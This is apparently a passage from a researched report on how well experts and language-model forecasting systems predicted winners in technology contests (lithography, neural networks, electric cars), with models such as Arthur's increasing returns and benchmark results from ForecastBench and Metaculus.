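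The forum's forecasts for immersion and EUV both covered 2009, so they don't quite show that experts can see a few years ahead but no further. The difference between the two methods was how much engineers still had to invent. Immersion modified machines that factories were already installing, and ASML, Canon and Nikon were all working on early versions. By August 2004 one supplier could report on 11,000 wafers from sixteen groups of users, according to SEMATECH's *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny, Symposium Finds* (2004). EUV still lacked a powerful enough light source, and its mirrors, masks and resists all needed development. The experts who picked immersion for 2007 were therefore partly describing work under way and partly making a decision, since they were the buyers and sellers of the machines.

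The experts' record looks much worse over the longer horizon. In 2001, nine years before the 45-nanometre generation was due, the planners' outline did not include immersion, the eventual winner. As late as April 2003, Harry Levinson of the chip maker AMD told an audience that work on immersion "has begun only recently" and listed bubbles in the water among its challenges (Levinson, 2003). The industry picked it nine months later. A forecaster who relied on the 2001 plan could have done well only by giving substantial probability to "none of these".

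### The receding date for extreme ultraviolet

McLellan, reporting a talk by the software executive Wally Rhines, shows that the industry kept forecasting EUV six or seven years ahead. In 2003 it expected EUV in 2009, in 2005 it expected 2011, and in 2006 it expected 2013. The date later moved to 2015. According to *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012), the industry in 2012 still hadn't chosen between EUV, immersion with several exposures per layer, and maskless methods for its 22-nanometre lines. The successor to that roadmap didn't report until its 2020 edition that chip makers were "finally" using EUV in high volume (IRDS, 2020).

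Each delay gave the sceptics more confidence, and some concluded that EUV would never come. McLellan thought it would never make economic sense. In 2009 Chris Mack, a lithography expert, bet his Lotus sports car that researchers would submit no EUV papers to the field's main conference in 2011, IEEE Spectrum reported. Mack lost, because research on EUV continued. His opponent, Vivek Bakshi, had expected mass production within a few years, and he was wrong too. Today EUV prints the most advanced chips, and Intel is using a second version, with a larger NA, in high-volume production, according to ASML (2026).

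The experts who favoured EUV picked the right winner but expected it about ten years too early. The sceptics were right about every near-term date, including that EUV would not be in volume production by 2012, but wrong that it would never replace 193-nanometre light for the finest layers. A company deciding in 2004 whether to build EUV machines needed good forecasts of both the timing and the outcome.

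The contenders can also be hard to classify. Pease described EUV as a form of X-ray lithography with 13-nanometre X-rays. On that view, the people who backed X-rays in the 1970s were right, but forty years early. Most engineers wouldn't accept this, because the older method used no lenses or mirrors and the two machines share very little. But a resolution rule that said only "X-ray lithography" would have caused an argument.

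### Neural networks and support vector machines

In machine learning, neural networks competed with support vector machines from the early 1990s until 2012. A neural network is made of layers of simple units, each computing a weighted average of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

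A straight boundary often isn't enough, so support vector machines use a shortcut called the kernel trick. Suppose that each example has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and that the classes can be separated only by looking at squares and products of these measurements. Instead of computing the squares and products, the program compares two examples x and z with the function

K(x, z) = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂².

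This gives the same result as comparing them on three new features, x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂², without computing those features. With other kernels, the number of implicit features can be enormous. The method is also mathematically appealing because training has a single best solution, whereas training a neural network can lead to many different ones.

The support vector machine came out of a Bell Labs group that focused mainly on its competitor, neural networks. Isabelle Guyon belonged to the group, along with Yann LeCun, a leading neural-network researcher, and Vladimir Vapnik, who had devised the widest-gap algorithm in the 1960s. According to Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, everybody was working on neural networks at the time. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for them. In 1991, with three months left before the couple moved to Berkeley, Boser tried out Vapnik's algorithm.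 Guyon proposed adding the kernel trick, which Vapnik resisted at first because it came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia.

Supporters of neural networks had evidence that they worked on real problems. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's system to read cheques, and at one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did poorly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines. A former Princeton student recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that neural networks seemed to be a backwater by 2008.

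The first results of the ImageNet competition then seemed to confirm that view. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, had built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, and in 2010 she started a yearly competition using 1.4 million of them. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with barely any improvement between the two years. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet. Its five best guesses included the right label for 85 percent of the images, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact". Within months Google had bought the Toronto team's company for $44 million, and the rest of the field went on to adopt neural networks.

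AlexNet's design differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. It had eight layers, against seven in a network he described in 1998, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in the earlier network. Training a network of that size required far more labelled images than anybody had collected in the 1990s. It also required graphics chips, which trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. More data and faster chips helped networks more than their rivals. A support vector machine with a kernel, in its basic form, compares every pair of training examples, so ten times as much data means a hundred times as many comparisons. The computation in one training pass through a network grows only in proportion to the data.

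It's hard to say how badly the experts did here, because those who dismissed neural networks in 2000 were right about every network anyone could train at the time. They were wrong to blame the method rather than the data and computers then available, which is much the same mistake as in the 1977 calculation about lenses. There were also clues to this mistake. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team, and his group trained a speech-recognition network on graphics chips, and the results surprised even him. He told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy the chips.

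This case is also evidence against any simple rule that short-term forecasts are reliable. In late 2011, a forecaster who knew the two previous winners would probably have given support vector machines a high chance of winning again, and would have been wrong within a year. Few researchers in either camp seem to have put dates and probabilities on their expectations, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. The remaining evidence of what they expected is mostly which method they chose to work on.

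### Battery cars and hydrogen cars

Carmakers have two main ways to build a car without exhaust emissions. A battery car stores electricity, and a fuel-cell car makes it on board from hydrogen. The accounting firm KPMG surveys car-industry executives every year, so there is a record of what they thought each year and how many were asked.

KPMG's *Global Automotive Executive Survey 2017* (2017) covered 953 executives in 42 countries, half of them chief executives or other top managers. In September and October 2016, 62 percent agreed wholly or partly that battery cars would fail because charging stations were difficult to build, and 78 percent agreed that fuel-cell cars would be the real breakthrough for electric mobility. KPMG attributed the faith in hydrogen to the hope that drivers could refuel quickly at a traditional station, whereas charging a battery took 25 to 45 minutes. It judged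 charging times to be "an insuperable obstacle to mass acceptance". One KPMG partner suspected that executives also favored hydrogen because they were attached to the existing infrastructure.

A year later, executives leaned further towards hydrogen. In KPMG's *Global Automotive Executive Survey 2018* (2018) of 907 executives, fuel cells became the top trend for the period to 2025, with 52 percent rating them extremely important, against 49 percent for battery cars. The share who expected battery cars to fail fell slightly, to 55 percent. For 2040, the executives projected an almost even split between battery cars (26 percent), fuel-cell cars (25 percent), combustion engines (25 percent) and hybrids (24 percent).

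In 2025, battery cars outsold fuel-cell vehicles by about 800 to one. People bought more than 20 million electric cars that year, a quarter of all new cars, and 65 percent of them ran on batteries alone, according to the IEA. That is about 13 million battery cars, compared with 16,011 fuel-cell vehicles sold worldwide, including trucks and buses, according to SNE Research's *Global FCEV Market Grows 24.4% YoY in 2025* (2026).

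The 2040 forecast for hydrogen could still come true, but that looks very unlikely. To reach a quarter of today's car market, about 20 million cars, sales of fuel-cell vehicles would have to grow about 1,250-fold in fifteen years, or roughly 60 percent a year. They grew 24 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hydrogen Vehicle Market Up 20.6% Year-on-Year in Q1*.

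The executives' answers also depended on how KPMG put the question. In the 2016 survey, the same people who expected battery cars to fail ranked them as the most important trend up to 2025, so someone who read only the ranking would have credited the industry with foresight. The prediction that battery cars would fail had no date or measure of failure, but even on a generous reading it is hard to reconcile with sales of 13 million in a year.

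Opinions differed by region. In Western Europe, 70 percent of executives expected battery cars to fail. In China, 34 percent disagreed that battery cars would fail, the highest share of any region. China now buys six in ten of the world's electric cars. Chinese executives may have judged the technology better, or they may have known more about what their government intended to support, but the survey can't show which.

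### Favourites that won

Sometimes the early favourite does win, as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography did despite its delays. IBM, Infineon, Intel and Motorola all backed it in 2004, and by 2012 it had attracted more industry investment than any other option for the next generation of chips. Its rivals to succeed optical lithography included electron projection, maskless writing and imprint. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, only EUV won, although ASML, which came to dominate the market, had to be pushed into it.

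The planners of 2001 also correctly expected a more routine change, the move from 248 to 193 nanometre light in chipmaking, which had happened at the leading edge by 2003. The IEA's yearly outlooks have also done well over short periods. Electric car sales in 2025 matched the forecast in its previous edition. It had projected that electric cars would make up 28 percent of the car market in 2026, and it now expects 29 percent, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026).

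Few people write about contests in which the favourite won on schedule, so a list of well-known contests will contain too many upsets. Henderson studied optical lithography because its survival was unexpected. Pease covered technologies that had failed, and Flagello subtitled his talk "A Fool's Errand". The story of neural networks is famous because it surprised people.

The distortion can be large. Suppose the favourite wins 70 contests out of 100, and writers retell half of the 30 upsets but only a tenth of the expected results. The published record then contains 15 upsets and 7 wins for the favourite. A reader would conclude that favourites lose about two times in three, when they lose three times in ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones, but they show why a count of famous failures can't serve as a base rate.

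Forecasters create the opposite bias when they grade themselves. In the foreword to KPMG's 2018 survey, the head of its car practice wrote that all the firm's provocative ideas from earlier years had become common knowledge. A fair count would need a list of contests drawn up before the results were known, with the favourite recorded at the time. The chip industry's roadmaps come closest, since they list every serious contender for each generation of chips, but they cover only one industry.

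The table lists the forecasts above that are specific enough to compare with an outcome. It includes routine successes as well as famous failures, but it is not a representative sample.

| Contest | Forecast | Date | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Optical methods stop at about 1.4 micrometres; X-rays or electron beams take over | Late 1970s | About 10 years | Wrong |
| Lithography | Leading-edge factories abandon optical methods | 1994 | 3–4 years | Wrong |
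| Lithography | 193-nanometre light succeeds 248 | 2001 | About 2 years | Right |
| Lithography | EUV or electron projection needed for the 45-nanometre generation | 2001 | 9 years | Wrong; immersion did the job |
| Lithography | Immersion is the likeliest method for 2007 to 2009 | January 2004 | 3–5 years | Right |
| Lithography | 157-nanometre light could be in manufacturing by 2008 or 2009 | January 2004 | 4–5 years | Wrong; it never reached volume production |
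| Lithography | EUV could be ready as early as 2009 | January 2004 | 5 years | Right technology, about 10 years early |
| Lithography | Nothing displaces optical methods | 2005 | 10 years | Right |
| Lithography | No EUV papers at the main conference in 2011 | 2009 | 2 years | Wrong |
| Machine learning | Neural networks are a backwater (prevailing view, no stated deadline) | 2008 | 4 years, to AlexNet | Wrong |
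| Cars | Battery cars fail (62%); fuel cells are the breakthrough (78%) | Autumn 2016 | 9 years, to 2025 sales | Wrong so far; about 800 battery cars sold per fuel-cell vehicle |
| Cars | Four drivetrains split the market almost evenly in 2040 | 2018 survey | About 22 years | Open; very unlikely for fuel cells |
| Cars | Electric car sales exceed 20 million in 2025 | 2025 | Under 1 year | Right |

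## Why are these contests hard to call in advance?

Experts may have picked losers because they reasoned badly, or because nobody could have known the winner at the time. A better forecaster can correct bad reasoning but can't do much about missing information. Economists have a simple model of the second case.

### A contest that luck decides

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Users switch one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at the time and keeps it. Half the users lean towards A and half towards B. A forecaster knows all this but not whose machine will wear out next, so the next buyer is equally likely to lean towards A or B.

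Each purchase makes a technology more valuable to later buyers, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Makers may learn from their customers' experience and improve the product. Users may also benefit directly when others use the same technology, as a railway does when connecting lines use the same track gauge, an example in *Path Dependence*. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

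Suppose that before anyone has bought either technology, a user who leans towards A values it at 100 and B at 81, and a user who leans towards B has the reverse values. Each purchase adds 2 to a technology's value for everyone. If B is 9 purchases ahead, its lead is worth 18, which is less than the difference of 19, so a user who leans towards A still buys A. If B is 10 ahead, its lead is worth 20, and this user buys B. From then on everybody buys B, its lead grows with every sale, and the market is locked in.

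Until one side is 10 ahead, all users follow their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each purchase, as if somebody were tossing a coin. Let P(d) be the probability that A wins when it is d purchases ahead. The next purchase changes the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so

P(d) = ½ · P(d + 1) + ½ · P(d − 1).

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line from 0 at d = −10, where B has locked in the market, to 1 at d = 10. Therefore P(d) = (10 + d)/20, and a technology that is 5 ahead wins with probability 15/20, or 75 percent.

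The better technology may not win. Technology B might improve far more than its rival A if enough people used it, but early buyers have no reason to choose B for that, since the benefit would go to later buyers. A forecaster who correctly judged B better in the long run could still be wrong about the winner.

This difficulty depends on increasing returns. If purchases did not make a technology more valuable, both types of buyer would keep buying their favourite and the market would settle near an even split, which is easy to forecast. The same happens if popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites, because buyers then move to whichever technology is behind.

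### The best possible score

A forecaster who gives the true probability p expects a yes-or-no Brier score of

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p · (1 − p).

This is 0.25 at the start of the contest and 0.19 when one side is 5 ahead. The table also gives the average number of purchases left before lock-in, which is 100 − d² for this kind of random walk.

| Lead | Leader's chance of winning | Best expected Brier score | Average purchases left |
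|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.24 | 96 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.19 | 75 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.09 | 36 |

No person or machine can beat these scores on average. A language model given everything ever published about A and B would face the same limit, because the forecast depends on the order in which buyers will arrive, which no publication contains.

The limit depends on what the forecaster knows and how evenly users divide between the technologies. Arthur defines the "small events" that decide a contest as those the forecaster doesn't know about, so someone who had seen the next month's orders could do better. If 55 percent of users leaned towards A, A would win about 88 percent of the time from an equal start, and the best expected score would fall to about 0.10. Good market research could therefore be very valuable even when users lean only slightly towards one technology.

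It is unclear how many real contests resemble the even version, and Arthur left open whether his results apply to the actual economy. In one of his examples, the car, he suggests that steam might have made the better engine if companies had developed it fully, and that gasoline gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline models were briefly superior. This example fits the model badly because American factories still built fewer gasoline cars than steam or electric ones in 1900, so any edge gasoline had by 1898 wasn't a lead in adoption.

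### Incumbents that keep improving

Both contenders in this model are new, but many new technologies compete with an established one that is still improving. The 1977 forecast that optical lithography had nearly reached its limit was wrong for this reason, and Henderson traces the error to three assumptions behind the calculation.

The experts assumed that lithography machines would keep their existing design, which focused light with mirrors and made an aperture above 0.167 very difficult. Machines that used glass lenses went on sale in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that customers would accept them. The experts also thought lens making was a mature craft, but Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made advances that took Western rivals years to match. The experts also assumed that chip makers would always need as much depth of focus as they did then, but by 1994 the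 leading factories managed with about a third as much, relative to the line width.

These assumptions reflected the products and customers of 1977, not laws of optics. Henderson argues that people in the industry took them for granted because they had spent years making small improvements to the same design. If that is right, experience in an industry can make this mistake more likely.

Improvements in the established technology also raise the standard that challengers must meet. The makers of the first X-ray machines aimed to print lines 1 to 1.5 micrometres wide. By 1994, a machine had to print lines about 0.1 micrometres wide to replace optical machines.

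Industries older than chipmaking show the same pattern. Henderson cites earlier research showing that household iceboxes improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, as did steam locomotives when diesel arrived. Gas lighting improved so much that it nearly bankrupted the young Edison Electric Company. All three incumbents eventually lost, so a forecaster who backed refrigerators, diesel and electric light would have picked every winner, but could easily have expected them to win sooner than they did.

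### Products that a new technology needs

A *complement* is a product that customers need in order to use a technology, such as charging stations for electric cars. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) studied how complements affected ten generations of lithography machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. From its first sale, every generation could print finer lines than the one before it. Some took over the market within a few years and others never did, so better performance can't explain the difference.

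Adner and Kapoor sorted the ten cases by two criteria. The first was whether the new machine needed new masks and resists, the two complements chip makers use with it. They measured that need by counting articles about mask and resist problems in the main trade journal. The second was how much the old machines improved after the new one went on sale. In the table, g-line and i-line are ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 436 and 365 nanometres.

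| Major new masks or resists needed? | Old machines still improving? | New generations | Time to overtake the old generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Proximity, projection, g-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| No | Yes | I-line | 7 years |
| Yes | Yes | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | Over 11 years on average; 157 nm never did |
| Yes | No | Electron beam, X-ray | Never |

The 248-nanometre machines show both effects. They went on sale in 1988, but existing resists did not work well with the shorter wavelength, and chemists took several years to develop one that did. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the older i-line machines print lines of 350 nanometres, down from 500. The newer machines took eleven years to overtake them.

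Adner and Kapoor's framework explains past contests well, but it has not yet been tested as a forecasting method. They sorted the cases after they knew the outcomes. They measured whether the old machines could improve by how much those machines did improve, which nobody knew when the new machines went on sale. Their count of articles also ran until five years after the launch. They say they don't promise accurate predictions, only better ones than a forecaster would make by ignoring these two factors.

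One of their four hypotheses also held only in part. They expected that a new machine facing a stagnant old one would win suddenly once its complements were ready. Electron-beam and X-ray machines were in this position in the late 1970s, but before their problems were solved, g-line machines, which needed no major new complements, went on sale and won the market. A forecaster who asked only whether X-rays would beat the older machines would have overlooked g-line machines.

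Adner and Kapoor made one forecast about an open contest, in a draft dated October 2011. They argued that hydrogen cars would not threaten gasoline cars for many years, even if engineers soon perfected the fuel cell, because a network of hydrogen stations would take decades to build. Sales so far support them. But most of the executives in KPMG's survey misjudged battery cars by making the same kind of argument about charging stations. A forecaster can easily see that a complement is missing, but also has to judge how fast somebody will supply it.

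### The hardware lottery

In AI research, the most important complement is the computer chip. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks lagged behind competing methods for decades and overtook them once researchers trained them on graphics chips. Training a network means multiplying large tables of numbers, which these chips do quickly because their makers designed them to draw images for video games. To forecast in 1995 that neural networks would beat support vector machines by 2012, an expert would have needed to foresee that sales to gamers would fund the hardware.

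*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, which also rely on large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do well. Because transformers train efficiently on these chips, they attract more investment and better software, which makes them look even stronger. This is much the same feedback as in Arthur's model. The feedback doesn't show that any rival is better than the transformer, and the paper doesn't claim that one is.

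Moving away from the standard hardware can break software or make it much slower. *The Grand Illusion* (2023) tested how well functions from three widely used machine-learning libraries moved between types of chip. On Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks, 44 percent of the tested functions from the PyTorch library failed partly or completely. Moving from graphics chips to TPUs made 81.4 percent of PyTorch functions more than ten times slower. These figures show how difficult it was to switch chips in 2023, but they don't show that a good idea lost because of that difficulty.

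Showing that a technology lost because of its hardware would be difficult, because nobody can rerun the contest with different chips. *Capsule networks*, a design meant to recognise objects from any angle, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and TPUs. They may have been a good idea without suitable hardware, or a weaker idea.

The hardware lottery can even help a forecaster over short periods. A new chip takes two or three years to develop, so a contender that runs well on today's chips has a visible advantage that will probably last for a while. A ten-year forecast also has to predict how chips will change.

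### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the outcome, because companies and governments act on them, as Japan's ministries did with the fax machine. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe how promises about a technology attract money and coordinate people's work, especially before there is a product to sell. Scientists who need funding therefore have a reason to promise a lot.

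Arthur expects the effect to be strongest in contests between standards, where a buyer's benefit depends on what later buyers choose. A belief about which standard will win can then come true even if there is little evidence for it. In the earlier example, if a respected forecaster backed either technology in an even contest, and buyers treated this as equivalent to five extra purchases, that technology's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

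Chip makers have acted on their own forecasts. Their 1991 roadmap predicted that 248-nanometre light would reach its limit, lines 250 nanometres wide, by 1996. When the technology meant to replace it was delayed, the 1997 roadmap lowered the limit to 150 nanometres, and the 1999 roadmap lowered it to 130 nanometres by 2001. Adner and Kapoor interpret these revisions as a collective decision to move research money back to the older method, which did reach 130 nanometres in 2001. The 1999 forecast was exactly right, but the companies that made it also did the work to fulfil it.

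Pessimistic forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's study of disk drives, in which a component stopped improving because companies that believed it had reached its limit moved their money to other technologies.

Money spent on a technology doesn't always help it win. According to Adner and Kapoor, engineers who developed calcium fluoride lenses for 157-nanometre lithography machines also learned how to make better lenses for the 193-nanometre machines that the new ones were meant to replace. IBM spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which did not win either.

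Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that chip makers typically promised a new lithography technology in their roadmaps within three to five years. More often than not it took twice as long, and in many cases it never took off. The dates may be optimistic because promises help to raise money, or because honest engineers underestimate how long the work will take. A forecaster who relies on the promised dates will usually predict a technology's arrival too early.

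### What does seem to predict winners

Evidence also suggests that some technological change is predictable. Experience curves are the best-tested example. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) used them to make probabilistic forecasts and tested these on 51 products and technologies. The method worked reasonably well, as did Farmer and Lafond's simpler cost trends.

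Adoption may be predictable too. The use of a successful technology often follows an *S-curve*, growing slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) developed a way to forecast any technology that follows such a curve, with a known accuracy. Their 90 percent range for the energy supplied in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours (trillion kilowatt-hours) a year for solar power and 4 to 17 for wind.

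Those ranges amount to a forecast that solar will beat wind, since the bottom of the solar range is just above the top of the wind range. If the method is as accurate as intended and misses equally often on each side, solar has at most a 5 percent chance of falling below its range and wind has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding its own. Solar would then have at least a 90 percent chance of supplying more energy than wind. The solar forecast doesn't specify which kind of solar cell will supply that energy, and the top of its range is sixteen times the bottom.

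These results are compatible with Arthur's model. Falling costs are one source of increasing returns, which make an even contest unpredictable at the start but more predictable once one contender is well ahead and still improving. Solar power has reached that later stage, but a new battery chemistry or chip design with a few pilot customers has not, and a forecaster can't yet know whether it will follow an S-curve. Even for technologies that do, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found biases in the standard ways of estimating the curve.

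Researchers on standards battles, in which incompatible formats compete, have listed the factors that help a contender win. Fernando Suarez (2004), in *Battles for Technological Dominance*, named four that concern the company, such as the number of customers it already has, and four that concern its surroundings, such as regulation. He also argued that different factors matter at different stages of the contest. Geerten van de Kaa and colleagues (2011), in *Factors for Winning Interface Format Battles*, found 29 factors in a review of the literature.

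The lists are useful reminders of what to check, but they mostly describe contests that had already ended, and hindsight makes such descriptions look better than they are. Brown and Michael note that once a technology has succeeded, people tend to explain its success by its own qualities and to adjust their memory of what they expected. A long list is also too easy to fit to past results. With 29 factors to weight freely, a researcher could almost always find weights that reproduce the results of a dozen finished contests, even if most of the factors were irrelevant.

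A fairer test is to apply a list of factors before the outcome is known. Van de Kaa and other colleagues did this in 2017 for battery and fuel-cell cars, using experts' judgments of how much each factor mattered, and concluded that battery cars had the better chance. They have been right so far. But battery cars already outsold fuel-cell cars by a wide margin in 2017, so anyone who picked the market leader would have made the same forecast.

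## How well do language models forecast events in general?

Researchers have tested language models far more often on elections, prices and sports than on contests between technologies. In those more common tests, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, although people disagree about how much the results prove. These systems do much more than ask a chatbot for a probability.

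### How a forecasting system works

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs dozens of simple forecasting bots that share one prompt but use different language models. Each bot searches for news, then gives its model the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also reminds it that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. Each bot collects five forecasts this way and submits a combination of them.

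In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in Metaculus's tournament. In spring 2026, the best came 18th out of 173, because other bot makers had learned to build better systems around similar models. Metaculus (2026) estimates that a good system adds as much accuracy as about nine months of progress in the models.

Two well-documented examples are Cassi AI's system and the AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Cassi's system starts by splitting the question into sub-questions and search queries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). To forecast whether sodium-ion batteries will have a tenth of the electric-car market by 2030, such a system might look up planned factory capacity, the price of lithium and the range of the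 first sodium-ion cars. Cassi's system then retrieves current documents and discards old or irrelevant ones.

Search matters because models have a knowledge cutoff. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prediction market on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. The market's odds jumped to between 95 and 99 percent when Elon Musk announced on 27 June that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. A model without search could not have used this announcement in its forecast.

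In the AIA Forecaster, each agent (a copy of the model) chooses its own search queries, basing the next one on what it has just found. On 498 questions from 2024, this scored better than a fixed set of three queries, which scored barely better than no search. In a live test on 64 markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.10 with search and 0.36 without. Without search, it did worse than answering 50 percent every time, though 64 markets is a small sample.

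The system next drafts several forecasts, because the same model can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. One run might miss an important article or use the wrong base rate. Averaging helps even when nobody knows which run is right. If half the runs give 100 percent and half give 0, picking one at random has an expected Brier score of 0.5, while averaging them to 50 percent always scores 0.25. The AIA Forecaster uses ten runs, and Cassi uses several models.

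When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten draft forecasts and write a final one, the result was less accurate than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements, such as two agents using different base rates, and runs new searches to settle them. Its answer replaces the average only when its stated confidence is high. Cassi's system also has a model examine the reasoning behind the drafts before it produces a final forecast.

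The last step corrects a habit. Language models hedge, so they tend to say 60 percent where 85 would be right. Alur and colleagues use *Platt scaling*, which stretches a probability *p* away from 50 percent:

log( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = √3 · log( p / (1 − p) ).

The correction raises a forecast of 60 percent to 67 and one of 80 percent to 92, but leaves 50 percent unchanged. It helps only if the model is too cautious. Moving 80 to 92, for example, improves the expected score only if events forecast at 80 percent happen more than about 86 percent of the time.

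The table shows how each step changed the Brier score on the 498 questions. Each row is a separate comparison, so the gains can't be added together.

| Step | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their own searches | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten forecasts, rather than one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor settles disagreements | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

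Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the system needed the final correction to beat them. The comparison would be unfair if stretching also improved people's forecasts, so Alur and colleagues gave the superforecasters the correction that suited them best. The superforecasters still scored slightly worse than the system. It is less clear what the supervisor adds, because the complete system's reported score, 0.1076, is the same as that of a plain average with Platt scaling.

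This was a backtest, and Metaculus does not accept backtests as proof that a system matches superforecasters because of *leakage*, in which a forecaster gets information about the outcome that it should not have. Alur and colleagues estimated that leakage affected about 1.65 percent of their search results and barely changed the score.

Changing the wording of the prompt seems to matter much less than any of these steps. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions. Only two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, the formal method of updating probabilities on evidence. Prompts about base rates seemed to help a little. The models are old now, but the pattern fits Metaculus's experience that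 better models and research improve forecasts more than clever prompts do.

### ForecastBench

The main comparison between language models and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, it gives the models 500 new yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from public data series, for example whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent than their recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction platforms, for example whether the United States will report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before a given date.

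Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on questions where the market scored 0.20 has done better than one who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.05. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, which for market questions it measures by the market's own Brier score.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. Compared with answering 50 percent to every question, the superforecasters' score was 68 percent closer to perfect and GPT-4.5's was 60 percent closer. The median member of the public fell from second to 22nd in the rankings in a year.

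The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. If that trend held, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028. Shortly before this estimate, the statistician Nate Silver had predicted that matching superforecasters would take ten to fifteen years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two.

The gap between language models and superforecasters closed slightly earlier than the trend suggested. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. This doesn't prove equal accuracy, since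 the test could miss a modest difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with the systems being ahead.

Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on dataset questions, which is less surprising because those questions mostly require looking up numbers and calculating base rates.

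### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs its own comparison, FutureEval, in which bots compete with people who forecast at the same time. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and selects for their records, answered 99 questions on politics, business, science and other topics. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that scored best on 198 other questions and compared their combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

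For a question that turned out yes, the bots' score is

100 · ln( bots' probability / Pros' probability ),

so zero means a tie and a negative number means the Pros did better. In summer 2026 the Pros finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points a question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December. That is roughly the difference between giving 70 percent and 69.8 percent to what happened. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 94 percent of the time.

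The gap has narrowed over a year by much more than what remains. In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros led by 20 points, roughly equivalent to giving the correct outcome a 70 percent probability when the models gave it 57 percent.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
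| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

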